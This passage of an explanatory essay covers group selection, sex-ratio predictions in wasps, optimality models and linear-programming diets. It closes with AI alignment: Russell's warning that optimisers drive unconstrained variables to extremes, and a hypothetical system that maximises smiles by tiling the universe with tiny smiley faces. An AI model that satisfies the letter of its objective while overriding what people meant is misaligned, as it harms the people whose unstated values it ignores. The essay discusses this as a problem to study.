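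Choosing the best individuals can lower the average when they do well partly by harming their neighbours. Suppose a gene makes a bird 1 gram heavier and each of its 15 cage mates 0.1 gram lighter. The gene gives a lone carrier a 1.1 gram advantage over its cage mates, so a breeder who picks the heaviest birds will spread it. Once every bird carries the gene, each gains 1 gram from its own copy and loses 1.5 grams because of its cage mates' copies, so each is half a gram lighter than if no bird carried it.

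Experimenters have seen the same reversal in other species. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that selecting individual plants for large leaf area produced plants with smaller leaf area, and that selecting individual beetles for a high emigration rate produced lines that emigrated less.

In the quail experiment, Muir and colleagues changed the effective objective without changing how they chose parents. They bred two lines of quail for weight at 43 days. They kept both lines 16 to a cage, gave them the same food, and ranked the birds with the same standard statistical method, which estimates a bird's genetic value from its own weight and its relatives' weights. Birds that died before weighing, usually after fights or pecking, counted as weighing zero. The only planned difference was that birds in one line shared cages with half-siblings, while those in the other shared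 cages with birds from different families.

That difference matters because it changes how a bully ranks. In a mixed cage, the birds it harms belong to other families, so their low body weights count against those families. In a family cage, they are its half-siblings, so their low body weights reduce the estimate of its own genetic value. Muir and colleagues calculate that keeping relatives together gave cage mates' performance a weight of about 0.23 in the selection, compared with 0 in the mixed cages, on a scale from 0 (pure individual selection) to 1 (pure group selection).

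The quail in family cages gained 1.30 grams per round of selection, and those in mixed cages gained 0.13. In the later rounds, fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6 per cent of the family-cage line and 8.5 per cent of the mixed-cage line.

The study's genetic estimates help to explain why the cage mates mattered so much. A difference of one standard deviation in a bird's genetic effect on its own weight changed that weight by about 5 grams. A difference of one standard deviation in its genetic effect on others changed each cage mate's weight by only about 1 gram, but there were 15 cage mates, so the total was about 15 grams. A breeder who looked only at birds' effects on their own weight would have missed most of the genetic variation in total cage weight.

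Muir and colleagues used the same estimates to calculate how fast each line should improve. Theory predicted gains of 1.8 grams per round in family cages and 0.1 in mixed ones, and neither observed rate differed significantly from the prediction. The test was not very demanding for the mixed cages, where the standard error of 0.40 was too large to distinguish the predicted gain from no gain or from one several times larger. Still, theory correctly predicted that the same ranking method would work far better in family cages than in mixed ones.

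### Moth larvae that cannot go far

*Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour* (Boots, Childs and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on the Indian meal moth in which no one chose the parents. The moth's larvae live inside their food and often eat one another. Mathematical models had predicted that they would evolve to be less cannibalistic if they could not move far. Females lay their eggs in clutches, so a larva that stays near where it hatched mostly meets its siblings. If it eats one, it destroys copies of its own genes, including any gene that inclines it to cannibalism.

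Boots and colleagues varied how sticky the food was by changing the amount of glycerol in it. Larvae in the stickiest food moved less than half as far as those in the runniest, but in preliminary tests the recipe had no significant effect on development time or pupal weight. The team kept three populations on each of five recipes for about ten generations. They then raised descendants of every population on the same standard food for two generations, so that any remaining differences would be inherited. From each population, they put 25 pairs of larvae in small dishes and checked four hours later whether one had eaten the other.

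Cannibalism was less common in larvae whose ancestors had lived in stickier food (p = 0.011), as the models had predicted. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Leaving out any one of the five food recipes makes the relationship statistically non-significant, although its slope hardly changes. The statistical model, as described, also has no term for chance differences between populations raised on the same food, which could make the result look more certain than it is. Population density was also lower on the stickiest recipe, so distance was not the only thing that varied.

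Early models, which allowed each neighbourhood to support only a fixed number of animals, would have given the wrong forecast. In these models, limited movement has no effect on altruism, because relatives who stay together also compete with one another, and this competition exactly cancels the benefit of helping. Boots and colleagues explain that the benefit remains if a neighbourhood can produce extra young, for example because there is empty space nearby. A forecaster therefore has to know how crowding limits numbers, as well as who meets whom, to predict even the direction of change.

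*Levels of Selection*, a set of university course notes (Sinervo, 1997), describes a related experiment by David Pfennig on tiger salamanders. Larvae ate one another less often when they shared a tub with half-siblings than with unrelated larvae, and least often with full siblings. Sinervo takes this as evidence that salamanders recognise their kin. Moth larvae would not need that ability for the effect that Boots and colleagues describe, because in sticky food the nearest larva is likely to be a sibling.

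### A gene that spreads by sterilising mice

Sometimes a gene spreads even though it harms the animals that carry it. House mice have a gene variant called the *t-allele*. A male normally passes each of his two copies of a gene to half of his sperm, but if he has one t-allele and one normal copy, 85 to 95 per cent of his sperm carry the t-allele. A male with two t-alleles is sterile.

The t-allele has an advantage among sperm but harms the mouse, so we should expect it to persist alongside the normal version. If selection acted only on the harm to the mouse, the allele would disappear, and if it acted only on the advantage among sperm, the allele would replace the normal version completely and leave every male sterile.

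Let q be the t-allele's frequency and m its share of the sperm in males with one copy. If mating is random, a fraction 2q(1 − q) of males have one copy and (1 − q)² have none, and only these males are fertile. The t-allele's share of all the sperm they produce is therefore

2mq(1 − q) / [2q(1 − q) + (1 − q)²] = 2mq / (1 + q).

The frequency stops changing when this share equals q, which happens at q = 2m − 1. If m is 0.85, the predicted frequency is 0.70, and 49 per cent of males are sterile. If m is 0.95, the prediction rises to 0.90.

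The observed frequency was about 0.36, compared with a prediction of 0.70. At 0.36, only about 13 per cent of males would be sterile.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin attributed the difference to group selection. House mice breed in small groups, and if by chance every male in a group is sterile, the group dies out along with its t-alleles. At a t-allele frequency of 0.70, every male would be sterile in about one in four groups with two breeding males, but in only about one in 17 groups with four. Muir and colleagues list this as an example of effective group selection.

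The t-allele may be rarer than the formula predicts because groups die out when their males are sterile. It would also be rarer if mice with one copy survived and bred slightly less well than normal mice, since the formula assumes they do equally well. To decide between the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how often groups die out this way and how well mice with one copy survive and breed.

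### Group selection or kin selection

Biologists disagree about whether results like these are evidence for group selection. Many prefer to explain them by *kin selection*, in which a gene spreads because of its effects on relatives who are likely to carry it too. Under the condition W. D. Hamilton gave in 1964, a behaviour that reduces an animal's fitness by c and raises its relatives' fitness by b can spread if c/b < r, where r is how closely they are related. This has the same form as C/B < F_ST.

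Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, argues that the group version is more general. In his view, Hamilton's relatedness is really the proportion of the variation that lies between groups, and family ties are only one way to increase it. In the table above, for instance, the restrainers in the 80 per cent group need not be close relatives. The calculation depends only on there being many restrainers in one group and few in the other.

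Goodnight also describes *contextual analysis*, a way to estimate how much each level contributes. Researchers measure a trait in many animals, count their offspring, and estimate how the number of offspring depends on the animal's own trait and, separately, on the average trait in its group. For the animals in the table, they would find that being a restrainer reduces an animal's number of offspring by 0.2, and that living in a group made up entirely of restrainers, instead of one with none, increases it by 1.

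Contextual analysis can be misleading. Suppose every group produces the same number of survivors. An animal of a given size still does worse among large neighbours than among small ones, so contextual analysis indicates group selection even though no group does better than another. Bashey and Lively (2009) point out that such methods sometimes indicate group selection incorrectly and cannot establish whether a population will evolve in response. They favour selection experiments, in which the researcher decides what makes a group successful.

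Defenders of group selection rely heavily on those experiments. Goodnight lists a dozen sets of laboratory studies, most on flour beetles, and every one found a significant response to group selection. The responses were larger than the classical models suggest. Later results have been less consistent. When Bashey and Lively selected groups of nematode worms by size, only one of their three experiments produced a response.

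Wade suggested two reasons for the unexpectedly large responses. Early models mixed the survivors of all the successful groups before forming new groups, which removed most of the differences between groups. Wade instead founded each new population from a single old one. The models also assumed that each gene has a fixed effect that adds to the effects of the others, so they left out effects that depend on which animals live together.

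Goodnight tested the second idea with communities of two flour beetle species. He selected whole communities for the population size or emigration rate of one species, and they responded. When he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. He then paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other. The differences in emigration rate returned, but those in population size did not. So the response in population size depended on the combination of the two selected species, and selection among individuals of either species could not have favoured that combination directly.

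Wilson and William Swenson put soil from a single well-mixed source into many flowerpots, so the pots began with almost the same microbes. They grew plants in the pots, then used soil from under the largest plants to start one new set of pots and soil from under the smallest to start another. Over several rounds, the two lines diverged. A forecaster who measured the initial differences between the pots would have predicted almost no response to selection, but those small differences grew as the microbes interacted.

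Critics of group selection doubt that it matters much in nature. Muir and colleagues, who are sympathetic to it, say that it works best when groups are small, closely related and seldom exchange migrants, and when unsuccessful groups die out entirely. Most biologists consider these conditions rare. Wilson replies that the experimental groups form much as they might in the wild. That answers only part of the objection, because in most of these experiments a person decides every generation which groups will leave descendants. The experiments show how a population responds to strong selection between groups, but not how strong such selection is outside the laboratory.

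Wilson also rejects the idea that kin selection explains Muir's hens. He says the cages held siblings under both methods, so kinship cannot account for the difference in their results. This argument about the comparison is sound, but he goes too far when he calls the hens' relatedness "beside the point". Muir's quail experiment used one selection method and varied only which birds lived together, and the birds housed with relatives gained ten times as much weight.

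Kin selection and group selection lead to the same forecast for the moths. Boots and colleagues explain their result as kin selection that arises because relatives cluster together. A supporter of group selection could say that sticky food made the patches of larvae differ more from each other. Both would expect the larvae to become less cannibalistic, as long as a patch with fewer cannibals could produce more moths.

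## Deriving the solution from the objective: sex ratios and other tested predictions

An *optimality model* predicts a trait by working out which of the available versions would leave the most descendants. The researcher names the quantity that selection should maximise, lists the options, states the constraints that determine what each option yields, and solves for the best one. Finally, the researcher tests a prediction that was not used to build the model. For the bird whose best clutch was five eggs, the quantity was the number of surviving chicks, the options were the clutch sizes, and the constraint was how much food the parents could carry.

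For many traits, unlike that bird's clutch size, the best choice depends on what others do. The forecaster then has to look for an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a term Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. A strategy here is an inherited rule of behaviour and involves no planning. It is stable if, when almost everyone follows it, no rare alternative leaves more descendants, and any alternative that does equally well while rare does worse than the established rule once it starts to spread.

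### Why about half of all offspring are male

The best-known prediction of this kind is the share of sons among an animal's offspring. *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (Hamilton, 1967) begins with an argument that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males as a group have as many offspring as females do. If only 20 per cent of a population is male, an average male has four times as many offspring as an average female.

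Suppose each mother in that population has ten offspring. A typical mother has two sons and eight daughters. If a daughter counts as 1 and a son as 4, her total is 16. A mother who has ten sons gets 40, so genes for having sons will spread. As males become more common, each son counts for less.

If a mother has a share x of sons and the population as a whole has a share r, her success per offspring is

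(1 − x) + x(1 − r)/r.

This changes with x at a rate of (1 − 2r)/r, which is positive when r is below one half and negative when it is above. At one half, a rare mother does equally well with any mixture of sons and daughters. Equal numbers are stable because, if mothers who favour sons become common enough to push r above one half, sons are worth less than daughters and those mothers do worse than others.

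If sons and daughters take different amounts of resources to raise, the total resources that parents devote to each sex become equal, rather than the numbers of sons and daughters. When a son takes twice the resources of a daughter, the stable ratio is one son to two daughters.

An equal sex ratio is often wasteful, though it may look like the balance a careful planner would choose. A population's growth depends mostly on its number of females, so its members could probably all do better by having somewhat more daughters, according to Plus Magazine's *Mathematics sex evolution and parasitic wasps*. Fisher's argument also holds where a few males father most of the young. Hamilton notes that polygynous mammals and birds commonly have a surplus of non-breeding males.

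### When brothers compete for mates

Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton asked what happens when they compete only with nearby males. In his model, n females lay equal numbers of eggs on one host, such as a fly pupa. The offspring mate among themselves, the males never leave, and the mated daughters fly off to find new hosts.

Take a mother who has a share x of sons while the other n − 1 mothers have a share r. Her success is the number of her own daughters plus the number of daughters, anyone's, that mate with her sons:

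W = (1 − x) + x · [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)] / [x + (n − 1)r].

The fraction is the number of females on the host divided by the number of males, which is the number of mates an average son gets. If S stands for x + (n − 1)r, the males on the host, then the females number n − S and the formula shortens to

W = 1 − 2x + nx/S.

Its slope as x changes is −2 + n(n − 1)r/S². At a stable ratio, a mother who does what the others do cannot gain by changing, so the slope must be zero when x = r. Then S = nr, the slope is −2 + (n − 1)/(nr), and setting it to zero gives

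r = (n − 1)/2n.

The slope falls as x increases, so this point is a maximum. The stable share of sons is 25 per cent with two mothers and 45 per cent with ten, and it approaches Fisher's 50 per cent as the number of mothers grows. With one mother the formula gives zero, which Hamilton interprets as just enough sons to fertilise all her daughters. Any further son would only take matings from his brothers.

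The table gives a mother's success when two females share a host. "Very few" means barely enough sons. Where both mothers have very few, they are assumed to have the same number.

| Her share of sons | Other mother has very few | Other mother has 25% | Other mother has 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Two mothers who both have very few sons get 2 each, the best result for the pair. Someone designing the population for growth would choose this arrangement, and someone who liked balance might choose 50 per cent sons for both, which gives each mother 1. Neither arrangement is stable, because in either case a mother gains by switching to 25 per cent sons. Hamilton remarked that a group selectionist should favour the first solution and a believer in a war of all against all the second, and was pleased that the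 true solution, 25 per cent, lay exactly midway between them.

A forecaster who thought of natural selection as a contest between neighbours would also get the wrong answer. A mother with 50 per cent sons outscores a neighbour with 25 per cent, by 1.33 to 1.17, but she would have scored 1.50 if she had also produced 25 per cent sons. Her descendants compete with the whole population, so outscoring one neighbour gives her no extra advantage.

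The result also depends on which genes control the ratio. A gene on the Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so daughters do not pass it on. Hamilton found that if such a gene controlled the ratio, the stable share of sons would be (n − 1)/n, twice as high. With mating across the whole population, there is no stable mixture. He calculated that if one male in 1,000 carried a Y chromosome whose sperm always fertilised the egg before X-bearing sperm could, and each female had two offspring, the expected number of females would be below one by the fifteenth generation.

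Hamilton had simplified the genetics, and he checked his formula with a computer simulation. In wasps, fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons. For two mothers, the simulation put the stable share of sons between 20.5 and 21.5 per cent instead of the formula's 25, and Hamilton did not know why.

The explanation is inbreeding. When a female has mated with her brother, her daughters inherit copies of her genes from their father as well as from her. Her sons have no father, so their relatedness to her stays the same, and daughters become relatively more valuable. Hamilton's corrected formula, published in 1979, multiplies (n − 1)/2n by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1). For two mothers it gives 3/14, or 21.4 per cent, which is within the range from his simulation. *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio* (Taylor and Bulmer, 1980) derived the stable ratio for both wasps' inheritance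 and the ordinary kind.

### Beetles, mites and jewel wasps

Some of Hamilton's evidence came from bark beetles, which let him separate the effect of competition between brothers from the effect of males having several mates. In *Poecilips gedeanus*, which has a way of life associated with sibling mating, an entomologist had found that only 21 of 196 beetles were male. In *Carposinus perakensis*, whose young adults leave before they mate, 26 of 58 were male. Other bark beetles also leave before mating, but one male then mates with up to eight females. Fewer males could mate with all the females in those species, yet about half the offspring are male, as Fisher's argument predicts.

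The mite *Acarophenax tribolii* is close to the extreme case of a single mother. A typical batch contains one male and 13 females, which develop and mate inside their mother. The male usually dies before birth.

Hamilton collected these observations from earlier publications, so they were not new predictions. A better test is to change the number of mothers and see how the proportion of sons changes. The jewel wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs in fly pupae, and its males can't fly. Hamilton cited an experiment in which females laid 59 per cent sons on previously used hosts with other females present, compared with 20 per cent in the controls. In his model for two equal broods, the best proportion of sons for either mother is never more than 25 per cent, and he concluded only that the direction of the effect agreed with the theory.

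In 1980 the biologist John Werren extended the theory to a second female whose brood differs in size from the first female's. Suppose the first female's brood is 10 per cent male. By the same calculation as before, without the correction for inbreeding, the second female's brood should be about 22 per cent male if it is as large as the first, 60 per cent if it is a quarter as large, and all male if it is less than about a seventh as large. A smaller brood should have a higher proportion of sons because its few sons will mate mostly with the first female's many daughters and hardly compete with one another.

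*Parasitoid Sex Ratios*, a set of class notes from the University of Maryland, describes how students can repeat the experiment. They let females from two strains use the same pupae in turn, and tell the broods apart by eye colour. According to the notes, a lone female has 5 to 25 per cent sons, and a second female has up to 100 per cent, depending on the size of her brood. When many females use one fly, the overall proportion of sons approaches 50 per cent. The figure for lone females is a weak test, because the theory predicts only that there will be enough sons. All-male broods are much stronger evidence, because few people would have thought of them without doing the calculation, and they appear under the conditions the theory predicts.

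Jewel wasps cannot always produce the sex ratio that would be best for them. In *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*, Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022) gave each of 12 mated females six hosts in succession. The share of sons rose with each host, although no other female was competing. Only daughters require sperm, so a female that runs low cannot produce every sex ratio the model assumes she can. Holditch and colleagues cite a finding that up to 18 per cent of females in wild populations have run out of sperm.

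### A simple rule inside the fig

Fig wasps seem well suited to testing Hamilton's model. One or a few females crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and usually die there, so researchers can later count the mothers by their bodies. The offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters leave. Edward Allen Herre's *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios* (1987) reported qualitative agreement with the theory in 13 species, for figs with one or two mothers. Many biologists came to regard the study of sex ratios as one of their field's great successes, a view that *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* repeats.

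Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, compared the formula with 36 data sets on 25 species. As the formula predicts, the share of males almost always rose with the number of mothers. It fell in only two of 33 data sets when a second mother was present, and in only one of 25 when a third was. The formula was less accurate about the size of the share, which averaged 1.5 percentage points below the prediction in broods with two mothers and 4.3 points below in broods with three. Greeff and Kjellberg found no species that fitted both the formula's predictions and its assumptions.

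Errors of this size barely reduce the wasps' reproductive success. A lone mother who has 10 per cent sons instead of 50 raises her success by 80 per cent, so selection strongly favours a heavy bias towards daughters. Near the best ratio, further precision gains her almost nothing. In Greeff and Kjellberg's worked example, a mother with 210 eggs who shares a fig should ideally lay 45 sons, but any number from 42 to 48 gives her at least 99.9 per cent of the best possible result. Even a correct model would predict the exact number poorly, because small changes in the other mother's brood can move the optimum by as much as these errors.

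The wasps may also reach roughly the right ratio without counting their rivals. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, killed females of five species after one hour of laying and found that 66 to 70 per cent of their offspring were male, compared with 14 to 21 per cent over a whole lifetime. Females lay most of their male eggs first. When several share a fig, they interfere with one another and each lays fewer eggs, so they mainly lose daughters.

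To see how well such a rule could work, suppose a fig has room for 180 eggs and every female lays 20 sons before any daughters. The table compares the resulting share of sons with the share given by Hamilton's corrected formula.

| Mothers in the fig | Eggs each | Sons under the rule | Sons under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 11% | just enough |
| 2 | 90 | 22% | 21% |
| 3 | 60 | 33% | 30% |
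| 6 | 30 | 67% | 40% |

The rule stays close to the formula for up to three mothers, then departs badly from it. Greeff and Kjellberg report that fig wasp broods become mostly male when the number of mothers is unnaturally high, which the formula never predicts. Someone who knew only the objective would predict the common cases well but not the rare ones, where selection has had little opportunity to correct the rule.

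Wang, Sun and colleagues concluded that the five species they studied do not adjust their sex ratios. Greeff and Kjellberg agree that laying sons first explains much of the pattern, but add that natural selection may have shaped that rule. Laying sons first cannot be the whole explanation, because in 13 species, mothers who shared a fig laid more sons each than lone mothers did, which crowding alone would not cause. In two of those species, fertile females still laid more sons when researchers had them share a fig with females that could not produce offspring.

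Some other wasps do not fit even the predicted direction. *Sex ratio and foundress number in the parasitoid wasp Bracon hebetor* reports experiments suggesting that females of that species have more daughters when another female is present. In the genus *Sclerodermus*, broods stay extremely female-biased even when many mothers share a host. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* (Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation after the fact, proposing that some of the mothers suppress the others' production of males. *Adjustment of sex allocation to co-foundress number and kinship* (Gardner and Hardy, 2020) had already extended the theory to mothers who may be sisters, but this too followed the observations, since experiments on the family to which *Sclerodermus* belongs had already shown that kinship mattered.

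New cases keep appearing, though they often test the theory only loosely. A nest in Uruguay contained 910 winged offspring of the parasitic ant *Acromyrmex argentinus*, of which 86 were male. An observer in 1924 had estimated that a third of the ants in a mating flight were male. *Novel Insights Into the Life History, Taxonomy, Host Use, and Biogeography* interprets both figures as consistent with Hamilton's theory, but any clear excess of females would have been consistent with it.

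### Alexander and the naked mole-rat

In the mid-1970s the zoologist Richard Alexander made a different kind of prediction, about an animal he did not know existed. Termites, and many ants, bees and wasps, live in colonies where a few individuals breed and the rest work for them. Biologists knew of no mammal that lived this way. Alexander asked what conditions had favoured this way of life in termites. Their ancestors lived in a safe nest that was also their food, and the colony could enlarge it for generations. A young termite could stay, help its relatives and avoid the dangers outside.

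He argued in lectures that a mammal in similar conditions would probably be a rodent that lived entirely underground in the tropics, in hard soil that kept most predators out, and ate large tubers. After a lecture in Arizona in 1976, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him that this described the naked mole-rat of East Africa, and put him in touch with Jennifer Jarvis, who had been studying the species for years. In 1981 Jarvis reported in *Science* that a colony has a single breeding female and that the other members work.

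The familiar list of predicted features comes from accounts published after Jarvis's discovery, some by Alexander and his colleagues, so nobody can check it against an earlier document. The list may have become tidier in the retelling. Vaughan's response is the best evidence that Alexander had been specific, because a vague description would not have brought one obscure rodent to mind.

Jarvis's colonies were new to science, but the animals were already in captivity. That does not weaken Alexander's prediction, because he had not used them to build his argument. A more serious limit is that he described where such a mammal might occur but did not show that every mammal in those conditions would live in such colonies. Several other African mole-rats also live underground and eat roots or bulbs, but are solitary. Applying his reasoning to all African mole-rats would have produced some wrong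 predictions.

### Can an optimality model fail?

Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin attacked this style of reasoning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They objected that biologists split an organism into separate traits and tell a story about what each one is best for. If a story fails, the biologists try another, and they seldom consider that the trait might have no function of its own. The spandrels of the title are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome. A dome on arches has these spaces whether or not anyone decorates them, but the mosaics in St Mark's in Venice fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the pictures.

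The clutch model shows how easy the adjustment can be. Suppose the birds lay four eggs instead of the predicted five. A researcher could decide that each extra egg lowers the chicks' chance of survival by 0.125 instead of 0.1, which would make the expected number of survivors, n(1 − n/8), highest at four. The model would then fit the observation without having predicted it. To test the model, someone would have to measure an extra egg's effect on survival independently.

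Maynard Smith had answered earlier criticism by Lewontin in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978), and he and Geoffrey Parker returned to the subject in *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (1990). They argued that a model of this kind assumes that organisms are optimal and tests whether the researcher has correctly identified what selection favours and what limits it. If the prediction fails, at least one of these ideas is wrong. The researcher may revise it, but then has to test the new version on something else.

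The correction for inbreeding meets that standard. It follows from how wasps inherit their genes and implies that more inbred species should have fewer sons than less inbred ones with the same number of mothers. Greeff and Kjellberg report some evidence that they do. The explanations for the remaining shortage of males in fig wasps are closer to what Gould and Lewontin complained about. Greeff and Kjellberg list 11 possible explanations, including fights between mothers and higher death rates among male larvae, and dismiss only four as unlikely. With so many available, a biologist could account for almost any small error in the predicted sex ratio.

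Averages can make a model look more accurate than it is. Greeff and Kjellberg discuss an objection from the biologist Steven Orzack that most fig wasp studies measure whole broods, while the theory is about individual mothers. If two mothers had broods of equal size, one with 3 per cent sons and the other with 40, the average would be close to the predicted 21 per cent even though neither mother had produced that ratio.

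Predictions are often hard to derive for vertebrates. Wild and West (2007), in *Sex Allocation Theory for Vertebrates*, note that researchers have usually relied on verbal arguments. Whether a population should have more sons or more daughters can depend on details of the animals' lives that are difficult to measure, and a researcher who makes assumptions about those details only after counting the young can explain either result.

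Parker and Maynard Smith's reply does not answer one part of the objection. If researchers respond to every failed prediction by revising the constraints, they never test the assumption that selection reaches the best available option. Houle and Rowe (2003), in *Natural Selection in a Bottle*, came close to testing it by studying fruit flies in conditions that they knew in detail. For more than 600 generations, keepers had moved the adult flies to fresh bottles every 14 days, so a fly that was not yet an adult on transfer day left no descendants. Only flies that began developing within about 30 hours of the start of each cycle reliably finished in time. Theory predicted that flies starting close to that limit would stop growing earlier and mature at a smaller size to meet the deadline. The late flies were no smaller than the others. Houle and Rowe suggested that an unknown constraint was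 responsible, but the failed prediction was the only evidence for it, so nobody could have used it to forecast the result.

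## Why the best-scoring solution is often extreme

Hamilton had to solve his model completely to predict that a quarter of the offspring would be sons when two mothers share a host. But a forecaster can often tell how many ingredients the best mixture will contain, or which amounts will be exactly at a limit, without finding the mixture. The best mixture tends to be more lopsided than people expect, for reasons that also apply beyond mixtures.

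### Three foods and two requirements

In a *linear programme*, the score and the requirements are linear, which means doubling an amount doubles everything it contributes. Suppose a shopper needs to get at least 8 units of protein and 8 of vitamins from three foods as cheaply as possible.

| Food | Cost per unit | Protein | Vitamins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

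The cheapest diet contains none of food C, the balanced meal that many people would pick. Two units of C meet both requirements exactly and cost 8. But 4/7 of a unit of A and 6/7 of a unit of B together contain as much protein and vitamins as one unit of C and cost 3.71, which is 0.29 less. Because everything is linear, each replacement saves the same amount, so the shopper should replace all of C. The resulting diet is 8/7 units of A and 12/7 of B, and it costs 7.43.

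The same argument works for any number of foods. If a diet contains more foods than there are requirements, the shopper can always exchange some foods for others without changing the total of any nutrient. Either the exchange or its reverse costs nothing extra, so the shopper can repeat it until one food is gone from the diet. With m requirements, at least one of the cheapest diets therefore has at most m foods. Such a diet is at a *corner* of the option space, meaning that it is not halfway between two other permitted diets. Other diets that tie for cheapest may contain more foods.

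The University of Waterloo's *Sensitivity Analysis* defines the *shadow price* of a resource as the change in the best score when one more unit is available. For a requirement, it is the added cost of supplying one more unit. Here the shadow prices are 0.36 for protein and 0.57 for vitamins. If the vitamin requirement rises from 8 to 9, for example, the cheapest diet becomes one unit of A and two of B, and its cost rises from 7.43 to 8.

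A unit of C supplies four units of each nutrient, which are worth 3.71 at these shadow prices, so C is worth buying only if it costs less. The cheapest diet contains no C at a price of 3.72 and only C at 3.70. Near the break-even price, a tiny error in the price of C can make a forecaster wrong about the whole diet, although the predicted cost will hardly change.

Manufacturers can use the same calculation to decide what to make. The University of Washington's *Sensitivity Analysis* describes a factory whose most profitable schedule leaves out one of four types of silicon chip. Making one unit of that type would reduce profit by $1,500, so its price would have to rise by at least that much before it was worth making.

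### The cheapest diet in America

In 1945 the economist George Stigler published an article on the cheapest diet that would meet a 154-pound man's nutritional needs. He considered 77 foods and nine requirements, including calories. He knew of no direct method for finding the minimum, so he eliminated foods that gave less of every nutrient per dollar than some other food, then experimented with the rest. His diet for 1939 consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, and cost $39.93 a year. He didn't recommend that anyone eat this diet, which included about a pound of flour and three quarters of a pound of beans a day.

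Two years later the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which solves linear programmes by moving from corner to corner. Dantzig (1990) writes in *The Diet Problem* that Stigler's problem was the method's first large test. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 working days between them to find the true minimum of $39.69, only 24 cents below Stigler's figure. Like Stigler's diet, the optimal one had five foods, although the corner rule allowed up to nine. It replaced his evaporated milk with beef liver.

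A more precise version of the rule counts only the requirements that the diet meets exactly, since a small exchange of foods can change the amount of a nutrient already in surplus. Bassi (1976), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, solved the problem again with 117 foods, 1975 prices and 16 requirements. The cheapest diet contained seven foods and supplied exactly the required amount of seven nutrients, as the rule predicts. It still included all five of Stigler's foods or close substitutes for them.

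The rule can also expose mistakes. An earlier paper of the same name, by Smith (1961), minimised calories instead of cost, with eight nutritional requirements. The reported optimum was 14 ounces of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, 1.4 cups of turnip tops and almost half a cup of wheat germ a day, totalling 349 calories. But in Smith's table, at most three nutrients are at their minimum, so a corner solution could have at most three foods. The figures must contain an error. Smith also lists ten foods in the simplex solution to Stigler's problem, despite noting that its nine requirements allow at most nine.

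Smith's second-best diet had 66 lettuce leaves, some cabbage and no wheat germ, but only 0.22 more calories than the best diet. As with the fig wasps, a forecaster could predict the best score much more accurately than the choice that produces it.

Natural selection can lead to corners too. *The number of active metabolic pathways is bounded* (De Groot, van Boxtel and colleagues, 2019) proves that a microbe growing as fast as possible in an unchanging environment can use no more minimal pathways than there are constraints on it, even though its enzymes do not behave linearly. This helps to explain why some fast-growing cells release nutrients that they have only partly used. *The common message of constraint-based optimization approaches* reviews many models of this behaviour and concludes that all of them depend on two constraints that limit growth. With only one, a cell could grow as fast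 as possible using a single pathway, so it would not need to combine an efficient pathway with a wasteful one.

### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to plan his meals by linear programming. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day. Since he worried most about hunger, he chose to maximise fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 computer and told his wife, Anne, that he would eat whatever diet it produced.

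The first solution was a slightly odd menu plus 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so his formula counted every gallon as making him fuller. He decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it.

The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig dissolved four in a cup of hot water and had to spit the drink out. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no upper limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day, which he says is how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began.

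The next menu had two pounds of bran. When he limited the bran, the computer replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Anne then designed a diet herself, borrowing some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

Incorrect data caused the vinegar problem, but the bouillon cubes would have been a good answer if the objective and requirements had been complete. A forecaster could have predicted something like them by looking for foods with a high dry weight and few calories. Salt, for example, has weight but no calories. Dantzig's name for the quantity, "fullness", had little to do with how the formula ranked foods, so someone who tried to imagine a filling meal would have wrongly guessed potatoes or porridge.

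### Variables that the objective leaves out

Dantzig cared about salt, but his objective and requirements did not limit it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

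*Edge instantiation* is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at an extreme that looks strange to people. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an article on a website about AI alignment and mathematics, treats it as a kind of unforeseen maximum, an option that scores higher than any the forecaster considered. In one of its examples, Bill Hibbard proposed giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, and Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the objective counts faces and ignores their size, making them smaller raises the score because the same material makes more of them.

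The argument's premises are that an optimiser does not automatically favour what people meant, however capable it is, and that human values are too complex for anyone to write down in full. If those values were simple, someone could put all of them into the objective, and even the most extreme solution would be one people wanted.

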